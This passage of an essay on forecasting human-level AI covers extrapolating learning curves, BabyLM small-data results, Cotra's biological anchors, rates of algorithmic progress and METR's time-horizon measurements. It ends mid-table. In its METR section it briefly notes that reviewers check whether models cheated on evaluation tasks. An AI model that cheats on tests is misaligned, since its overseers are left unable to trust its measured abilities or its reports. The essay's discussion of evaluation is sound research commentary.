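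It is hard to tell how much human expertise went into these results. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge described guiding Claude's approach. *Q* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes an account in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that even a generic request can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and check the answer.

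Byrnes explains such successes by saying that he thinks language models still get most of their ability from imitating people, and that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then changes them comparatively little. In his July 2026 post, he estimates that if reinforcement learning used half of the computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in. On this view, a model uses ideas that mathematicians built up over centuries, whereas AlphaZero worked out its own. The work on fluids partly fits this description. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used language models to prove a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and Scientific American traces their approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

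But a small change to a model can make an enormous difference to what it achieves. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right solves it once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance to 95% per step, the model succeeds in

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of its attempts. Byrnes uses the example to argue that the trained model hasn't necessarily discovered a new kind of solution. That may be true, but if recombining familiar steps is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it might also be enough for a great deal of other science.

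In June 2026, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used for the future of language models, and compared them instead to chess programs, which get stronger with every version and will never take over the world. But in December, after the Riemann proof, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) that he still considers the brain's learning method different from language models and more powerful. He admits that he finds it hard to predict from this what language models will be unable to do. *Foom & Doom 1* does contain one fairly clear test, which is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without any human help.

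If language models pass that test and go on to become superintelligent, Byrnes will have been wrong about them, but he could still be right about how quickly a child-like learner would develop, because his estimate of zero to two years doesn't depend on language models failing. Superintelligence might then arrive before any developmental AI had reached the level of a ten-year-old, which would make $T_S - T_{10}$, the interval that is supposed to be long, negative.

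## Whether learning speed can be extrapolated

Premise 2 of the argument is that a machine's rate of development so far shows when it will reach the adult level. It does not depend on a theory, such as Byrnes's, of why a child-like learner would grow up quickly. If the premise holds, two dated test results should be enough to make the forecast, but the answer depends heavily on which curve the forecaster draws through them.

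### Three curves through two points

Suppose a developmental AI matches a three-year-old at the start of 2028 and a ten-year-old at the start of 2030. It has gained seven years of mental age in two years, or 3.5 per year. If it continues at that rate, it will gain the next ten in another 2.9 years and match a twenty-year-old in November 2032.

But its mental age has also multiplied by 10/3 in two years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will double from ten to twenty in

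$$2 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (10/3)} \approx 1.15 \text{ years},$$

which is late February 2031.

The system's mental age might also level off, with the gap between it and some ceiling shrinking by the same proportion each year. If the ceiling is 15, the gap falls from 12 to 5 in the first two years. The system then reaches about 13 at the start of 2032 and 14 at the start of 2034, and never matches a twenty-year-old.

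| Assumption | Mental age at the start of 2029 | Matches a twenty-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional growth | 5.5 | February 2031 |
| Constant gain per year | 6.5 | November 2032 |
| Levels off at 25 | 6.8 | September 2035 |
| Levels off at 15 | 7.3 | Never |

All four curves fit the two results exactly. A third test, at the start of 2029, would help distinguish them only if it were very accurate, because the curves are less than two years of mental age apart at that point. If the system scored 6.5, give or take a year, every row of the table would still be plausible. For a curve that levels off, a score of 7 would put the ceiling at 19, so the system would never match a twenty-year-old. A score of 6.75, three months lower, would put the ceiling at 31, and the system would match a twenty-year-old in mid-2034.

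An error in the 2030 result also changes the forecast date. If the "ten-year-old" system is really at the level of a nine-year-old, constant yearly gains give a date around the end of August 2033. If it is at the level of an eleven-year-old, they give the end of March 2032, seventeen months earlier. Errors of this size are easy to make, since Thurstone's two definitions of mental age differed by almost nine months for the same child in the earlier example.

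The forecaster also has to choose which measure of progress to extrapolate. The number of digits people can repeat grows by two between ages five and ten, and by one between ten and adulthood. Suppose a machine went from the five-year-old level to the ten-year-old level in one year. It would then go from ten to twenty in two years if its mental age kept rising at the same rate, but in six months if the number of digits it could repeat did.

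### Learning curves and their floors

Engineers can measure a machine's learning much more often than once a year. As a language model trains on more text, its error usually falls along a curve like this:

$$\text{error} = a \times D^{-b} + c.$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $a$ sets the scale, $b$ sets how quickly the error falls, and $c$ is an error floor that more data can't lower. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses this form for a model's error in predicting text. The floor is then the unpredictability of the text itself, since even an excellent reader can't always guess the next word.

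Take a test on which the floor is 4% and $b$ is about 0.3. Every tenfold increase in data then halves the part of the error that is above the floor:

| Words of training text | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% |
| 10 million | 20% |
| 100 million | 12% |
| 1 billion | 8% |
| 10 billion | 6% |

The first halving takes 9 million extra words and the fourth takes 9 billion. If the machine reads 10 million words a year, it gets from 36% to 20% in its first year, to 12% after ten years and to 8% after a hundred, but it never reaches 3%.

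The floor is hard to detect early on. A forecaster who had only the first two rows and assumed no floor would predict an error of 11% at 100 million words, close to the true 12%, but 3.4% at 10 billion words, where the true error is 6%.

Slow progress on such a test can still mean fast progress at useful work. In a twenty-step problem like Byrnes's, halving the error rate per step from 12% to 6% raises the success rate on the whole problem from about 8% to 29%. So the same training run can appear to be slowing down or speeding up, depending on which of these two rates its owners publish.

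### One system in training, or a series of systems

A learning curve describes one system as it trains, but most evidence of AI progress comes from comparing different systems, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The later systems usually have better algorithms and much larger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year.

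If the company behind the hypothetical system followed that trend in computation, it used 25 times as much in 2030 as in 2028. To stay on the trend until November 2032, it would need about

$$5^{2.86} \approx 100$$

times as much again. If its investors refused to pay, progress might slow down even though nothing had gone wrong with the way the machine learns.

A better design can have the opposite effect. BLiMP tests a model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-410m scored 80.5% after training on about 230 billion words. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM contest, scored 81% after training on 10 million words, about 23,000 times fewer. Part of the advantage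 is specific to this kind of test, since GPT-BERT also trains by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, and models that do so tend to score better on it. Even so, nobody could have predicted GPT-BERT's score by extending Pythia's learning curve.

Estimates of an AI's equivalent human age at two points in time therefore mean little unless its developers explain what they did in between. They may have let one system learn for two years, or they may have replaced it with a new one and spent 25 times as much on it.

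### Words, hours and tokens

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, which comes to 12 to 120 million by age ten. A keen reader might add about 50 million from books. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. The BabyLM organizers' limit of 100 million words is a rounded-up estimate for that age.

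Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 14 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times what even a ten-year-old in a talkative family has heard. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that one of Meta's smaller Llama models, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, had the equivalent of 821,250 years of listening at 30,000 words a day.

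Words are only part of a child's experience. If a child is awake for 13 hours a day on average, ten years contain

$$10 \times 365 \times 13 \approx 47{,}000$$

waking hours. Even at the high estimate, the child hears only about 2,500 words in each of them, and spends the rest of the time looking, touching, falling over and arguing about whose turn it is. Frank's 2023 article suggests that this rich sensory experience may help explain why children need so few words. The other explanations he considers are that evolution has given children a head start, and that they learn language by taking part in conversations. He also warns that tests for children tend to be simple and come with a lot of help, while language models often get complex reasoning problems, so some of the gap may come from the tests.

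Comparisons of physical skills have a similar problem. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's driverless cars, which had logged millions of hours. But the teenager has already spent about 80,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. Those hours matter when estimating how long a machine would take to learn everything from scratch, but they are hardly relevant to an employer who wants it to learn a new job within a week.

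### Results with a child's share of text

The BabyLM contest limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, which removes the difference in quantity between what models and children receive. Under the current rules, a model can usually go through its text up to ten times. Choshen and colleagues set the limit on repetition partly because children don't hear all their input hundreds of times.

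On BLiMP, which covers mostly common constructions, GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers a little under 90% of the time, and when several people vote, the result agrees about 96% of the time. *A retrospective analysis* describes a harder test of rarer constructions, on which a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on 10 million or 50 million words did hardly better than guessing at forming questions. By about age five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

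*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 contest, which attracted 32 models. In the 100-million-word category, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4. The organizers also entered several versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, for comparison, and the best scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word category, the new winner led by only 58.3 to 57.3. A year of work therefore produced little or no gain on this measure, although the new limit on repeated reading makes comparisons with earlier years difficult.

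As of 6 May, the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word category, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That was still below GPT-BERT's 86%.

Different skills also improve at different rates. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard at home. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's transcripts, an average of 142,000 tokens per family, got about 55% on a grammar test. With all the families' transcripts, twenty times as much text, it got 67%. On a test of everyday knowledge, it got 50% both times, the same as guessing.

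Some skills don't improve steadily. Charpentier and colleagues tested whether models could form the past tense of invented verbs, and found no change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then a fairly steady rise. Many models started well at keeping track of which objects were in which box, got worse and then recovered. A forecaster who extended either curve from its early part would have got the direction wrong.

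### Why a child's next word teaches more

Children's own learning doesn't follow a straight line. Frank's 2026 paper compares learning a word to filling a bucket, with each time the child hears the word adding a drop. If the drops stayed the same size, twice as much listening would double the odds that a child knows a given word. Frank fitted a more flexible version to the vocabularies of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, in which the odds grow as a power of age:

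$$\text{odds} \propto \text{age}^{\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the drops are constant in size. In the children's data, $\kappa$ averaged between 10.6 and 13.3. If $\kappa$ is 11, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by $2^{11}$, or about 2,000. A word with odds of 1 to 1,000 at eighteen months would have odds of about 2 to 1 at three years. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

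Frank also trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The models' values were close to 1. They kept learning, but each word they learned did not make the next one easier the way it seems to for a child.

The children's acceleration has several possible causes. Their memory improves, they recognize familiar words faster, and they use words they know to work out new ones. Parents supplied the vocabulary lists, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from clearer pronunciation. Whatever the cause, the curve can't be extended to adulthood, because children's growth speeds up in the first three years and levels off in many skills by the end of the teens. Forecasting even a machine that developed exactly like a child would require different curves at different ages.

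Large language models acquire one ability that resembles learning to learn. They can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to the network. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't do this reliably, and they cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model may therefore become a quick learner even if its early results give no reason to expect it.

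### Learning after release

Continual learning means keeping new skills and knowledge while working, as people do. A language model's network normally stays fixed after release, so the model has no growth curve, and the public sees only the jumps between versions.

The Second Thoughts essay compares a model to a new employee who is always in the first hour of the job. In the essay, a programmer who finishes one part of a large project understands the rest better and may see a reason to rethink the whole plan. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, that understanding disappears. A long record of the work can help, but the essay expresses doubt that this would be enough for large projects, because models need a lot of computation to process very long records.

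The author also doubted that models learn new ideas from a few examples, citing their trouble with ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has since greatly weakened that example. The thousands of agents OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026 also suggest that models can finish very large projects without learning on the job as people do. But neither success shows that a model can keep getting better at the same job for years.

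Developers could let the networks keep changing after release and then merge what each copy learns. The essay points out that a copy apprenticed to an accountant would learn about particular clients as well as about accounting. Its owners would need a way to remove the clients' secrets before sharing its skills with other copies. If they managed this, a released system would have its own growth curve, but forecasters would need several years of results to see its shape.

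### What can be speeded up

A computer can read a novel in seconds, and with enough processors it can play thousands of games of chess at once. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. Practice on this scale works when the machine can generate its own practice and get quick feedback.

Learning is harder when feedback is slow. The Second Thoughts essay estimates that current training gives a model roughly one bit of information per attempted task: whether it succeeded. That may be enough when a task takes a minute, but it is very little for a task that takes a month, and Turing's complaint about teaching by rewards and punishments applies again. Physical experiments can be slower still. Engineers can simulate a robot dropping a plate because they know how plates fall, but a new drug's unknown side effects can't be simulated, so somebody has to give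 it to patients and wait.

Social experience is also hard to speed up. A machine that thinks 100 times faster than the people around it still has to wait for them to finish their sentences, and it has to wait until next summer to learn whether they kept a promise about next summer. Simulated people might be a substitute. The BabyLM organizers let teams try something like this in 2025, and the winning team in that category had a larger model grade the stories written by the model it was training for coherence, readability and creativity. But Choshen and colleagues report that none of the models trained with such feedback beat the best ones that learned from text alone.

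A small amount of slow experience can take up most of the time. Let $s$ be the share of childhood that has to happen at normal speed, and suppose the machine lives through the rest $k$ times faster. Ten years of development then take

$$10 \times \left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right) \text{ years}.$$

With $k = 100$ and everything sped up, that is 37 days. If 5% has to happen at normal speed, it is about seven months, and no increase in $k$ can bring it below six months. Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks from "birth" to adulthood allows for almost no experience at normal speed, since just 1% of eighteen years is 66 days.

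The slow share may also grow with age. Suppose it is 5% up to the ten-year-old level and 30% from ten to twenty, because adult skills depend more on long projects and other people. The machine would then take seven months to reach the ten-year-old level and just over another three years to reach the twenty-year-old level. Someone who extrapolated from its early pace would expect the second stage to take seven months as well.

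A thousand copies of an AI can each run a different month-long experiment at the same time, provided their owners can combine the results, but they can't speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before.

### Does childhood have to be long?

Human childhood is long partly for reasons unrelated to learning. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so the brain has to do much of its growing after birth. The child then has to eat, sleep and grow a body. A machine has none of these problems. Greater intelligence also doesn't seem to require slower development among people, since bright children are usually ahead of their classmates.

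Across species, however, chimpanzees grow up more slowly than mice, and humans more slowly than chimpanzees. That could mean a powerful mind needs a long time to learn, or merely that big brains take a long time to grow. Gopnik's observation that young children are flexible learners but poor planners is a better reason to think childhood is useful. A learner that settled on a way of doing things too early might learn quickly at first and then get stuck.

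The order of learning clearly matters in some subjects, since nobody learns algebra before numbers. But when BabyLM teams arranged their text from simple to complex, the results didn't consistently improve. They had more success when the order depended on how the text affected the model being trained. So order can affect how well a machine learns, even if the best order isn't the one a child follows. These experiments used small models and text, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot should crawl before it walks.

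A developer with a working developmental AI could test whether its learning speed can be extrapolated. One copy would get its lessons in roughly a child's order over two years, and another would get the same lessons in shuffled order over two months. If the second copy did as well as the first on tests that neither had seen, the developer would have chosen the two-year timetable rather than needed it, and it couldn't be used to predict how long the next stage had to take.

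## Forecasts from computing power and the brain

Another way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to estimate how much computation it takes to produce a human-level mind, then work out when somebody will be able to afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. This method doesn't require knowing how fast a machine learns. The estimate of computation usually comes from the brain, the only human-level system that anyone can measure.

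### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known estimate of this kind in a 1998 paper, "When will computer hardware match the human brain?" He began with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second.}$$

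The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio to get $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain. He compared computers with animals in the same way. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, so scaling by weight gives it about 1/3,500 of the computing power of a human brain.

Moravec expected cheap machines to match his estimate of the human brain's computing power in the 2020s, and he was about right, since a good gaming card now performs nearly $10^{14}$ operations per second. That is not enough to create a human-level mind, because he had estimated the computation needed to run one, and training a neural network takes much more computation than running it.

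### Six anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the cost of training such AI, and Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Cotra started with a colleague's estimate that the brain does between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. Multiplying about $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, by one signal per second and one operation per signal gives a figure in the middle of that range. She then allowed for engineers being worse designers than evolution, and settled on $10^{16}$ operations per second for a human-level machine.

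A neural network of that size would have about $10^{15}$ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about $10^{11}$. The computation needed to train the larger network depends on its "horizon", which is roughly how long it takes to see whether an action worked. For a bet on a slot machine this is less than a second, while for founding a company it may be ten years. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the computation needed by a thousand.

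She also tried three estimates that didn't use such a network, and gave each of the six a weight:

| Anchor | What it measures | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity while growing up | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
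| Genome | Training a network with as few parameters as the genome, slow feedback | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback after years | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six figures were too low. For the lifetime anchor, Epoch AI counts growing up as the period from birth to age 32, about a billion seconds. The evolution anchor multiplies $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{20}$ animals and $10^5$ operations per second for each animal. It treats every animal as a nematode worm, because other animals hardly affect the total.

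### From a cost to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations. The lifetime anchor would have cost \$10 million, which many companies could afford. An anchor of $10^{33}$ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, about twenty times all the money in the world by Alexander's estimate.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both take 2.5 years, each halves eight times by 2040, and the price of the $10^{33}$ training run falls to

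$$\frac{\$10^{16}}{2^8 \times 2^8} \approx \$150 \text{ billion}.$$

Cotra also expected the largest training budget to reach \$1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which comes to about \$180 billion in 2040. With these round numbers, somebody could afford the run in about 2040. Her full model spread each anchor over a wide range of values and gave later dates, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

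Changing the settings didn't move the median much. Alexander gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut the maximum share of the economy spent on training from 1% to 0.1%, and altered the growth rates. Together these changes moved the median only 13 years later, to about 2065. This made the forecast look robust, but he hadn't tested a rate of algorithmic progress close to the actual one.

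### Why 2052 now looks too late

Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. She had ignored that companies could also train each model for longer. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become only 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient, tripling their efficiency annually.

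Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by counting a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of computation. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took roughly $10^{23}$ operations to train, so reaching $10^{33}$ requires ten tenfold increases. At the two rates, that takes

$$\frac{10}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 18 \text{ years} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{10}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 9.7 \text{ years}.$$

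When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the model's median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, puts the central estimates of models based on computation in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it.

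Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper on image recognition, which measured how much computation successive programs needed to match AlexNet's 2012 result. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a target that nobody has reached and might have to solve several separate problems first. But by 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found much faster gains on hard ones.

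She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", but her forecast was still too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out a likely reason, that she entered important rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Allowing for algorithms to improve anywhere from 30% to 200% a year would have made early dates much more probable in her model.

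### The objection to brain anchors

In his 2022 article, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon does so, measures it, and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon. He could extrapolate the growth of ships perfectly and still learn nothing about space travel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the serious version of this objection in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to find a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have bought an aeroplane at any price in 1900, for example, but a modest amount of money would buy one in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had three decades to find better ones.

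Alexander replies that no such break has happened. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and correcting one of her numbers is almost enough to correct her forecast date. He considers the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by thinking for longer, a real change but not the revolution Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Some critics think they were just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander does agree that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050.

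He also says that the strangest anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. He admits that this may have been luck. The remaining anchor could still be wrong, but when effective compute grows quickly, even a large error in the anchor moves the date only a little. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the anchor, the date is 5.4 years later at Cotra's rate of growth and 2.9 years later at Crox's.

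David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific criticism in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had compared engineers with evolution using examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Human designs came out about 300 times worse in these comparisons, give or take a factor of ten. She settled on a smaller penalty after also comparing AI programs with animals, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player with a honeybee. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the engineering examples had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, even though an estimate of how good AI algorithms are at a certain date should depend on the date.

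The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two numbers. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but the error turned out to be in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which he mentioned only briefly.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate it at about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Crox's comparison.

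Gundlach's team found that some innovations help more in larger models, so some of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures for this effect. To match the results of LSTMs, the older kind of network it replaced, the transformer needs about a sixth of the computation in a run of $10^{15}$ operations, and about a ninetieth at the size of the first transformers in 2017. Between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling every seven months. For a run fixed at $10^{18}$ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

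This is a problem for any forecast that multiplies growth in computation by growth in efficiency as if they were independent. If companies stopped building data centres, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. Forethought adds that much larger computers might make new kinds of improvement possible, so the past rate of improvement could underestimate the future rate as well as overestimate it.

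Anthropic's figures suggest that algorithms have recently mattered more than the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

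The lowest of Cotra's neural-network anchors, $10^{30}$, is ten thousand times larger than $10^{26}$. But her anchors are for the algorithms of 2020, and six years of progress make each operation worth more:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What $10^{26}$ operations in 2026 would be worth in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 3-fold (Crox) | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $5 \times 10^{30}$ |

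So a typical Claude model of 2026 is either about 2,000 times short of that anchor or already past it, depending on the estimate.

Progress is also hard to measure directly. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to Radar Digital, improvement on other measures of ability has not sped up nearly as much.

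Ability can also rise while the loss stays the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecast based only on how well models predict text would have missed these gains.

### Ten years of brain activity and thirty

The same arithmetic gives a distance between a ten-year-old and an adult. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs about

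$$10^{15} \times 10 \times 3.16 \times 10^7 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

operations in ten years and $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ in thirty, a ratio of three. Suppose a company can just afford to train a machine with the first amount, and nothing changes except its algorithms. It can match the second amount when they have become three times as efficient. At a sixfold yearly gain, that takes

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 6} \approx 0.61 \text{ years},$$

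or about seven months. Slower estimates of algorithmic progress give longer times:

| Estimate | Time to become three times as efficient |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 4.2 years |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 25 months |
| Language models, training run fixed at $10^{18}$ operations | 21 months |
| Crox's comparison | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 7 months |

If the company's training runs also grew fivefold a year, as the largest have since 2020, the seven months would shrink to four. None of these figures suggests that the adult level is far from the ten-year-old level, but they are weak evidence because we can infer very little from the calculation about what the machine could do.

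OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, almost exactly ten years of brain activity by this estimate, yet it got most four-digit sums wrong and couldn't have looked after a pet. An operation count measures how much work a brain or computer has done, but much of that work may teach it nothing. A child who spent ten years in an empty room would learn far less than one who went to school, though their brains would perform about the same number of operations.

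The brain's speed is also uncertain by a factor of 10,000. This affects the forecast dates but not the ratio, since the same speed applies to the child and the adult. Ten years of brain activity could take between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would take about five years to cover that range.

The calculation leaves out the head start that evolution gives a child, so it probably underestimates the computation needed to reach both levels. It may also overstate how far apart they are. If developers had to use $10^{30}$ operations to make up for evolution, a tiny fraction of the $10^{41}$ in Cotra's table, the totals for the ten-year-old and the adult would differ by less than one part in a million. A company with enough computing power for one would then have enough for the other.

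Thirty is also a rather arbitrary age to choose for an adult. Using eighteen instead lowers the ratio to 1.8 and the wait to about four months, although many people learn most of their profession after that age.

Forecasters have no superintelligent brain to measure, so they have to guess how much computation superintelligence would need. If it needed a thousand times as much as an adult, algorithms improving sixfold a year would make up the difference in just under four years. At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, it would take 26 years.

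## Forecasts from trends in measured ability

The amount of computation that went into a machine is a poor guide to what it can do, so other forecasters measure AI models' abilities, plot the results against the models' release dates, and extend the line. They mostly use METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

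### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. An AI model then attempts each task six times. A program marks the results, and reviewers check whether the model cheated.

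Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $\alpha$ reflects how able the model is, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half.

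Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, meaning it has even odds of completing a one-hour task, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) at two hours and 1 to 4 (20%) at four hours. At fifteen minutes they are 4 to 1 (80%), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be the time a model can work without help. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

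The people that METR times are also new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months.

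Part of that change came from measuring the same models on a new set of tasks. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

In November 2026 METR published another update, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

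| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
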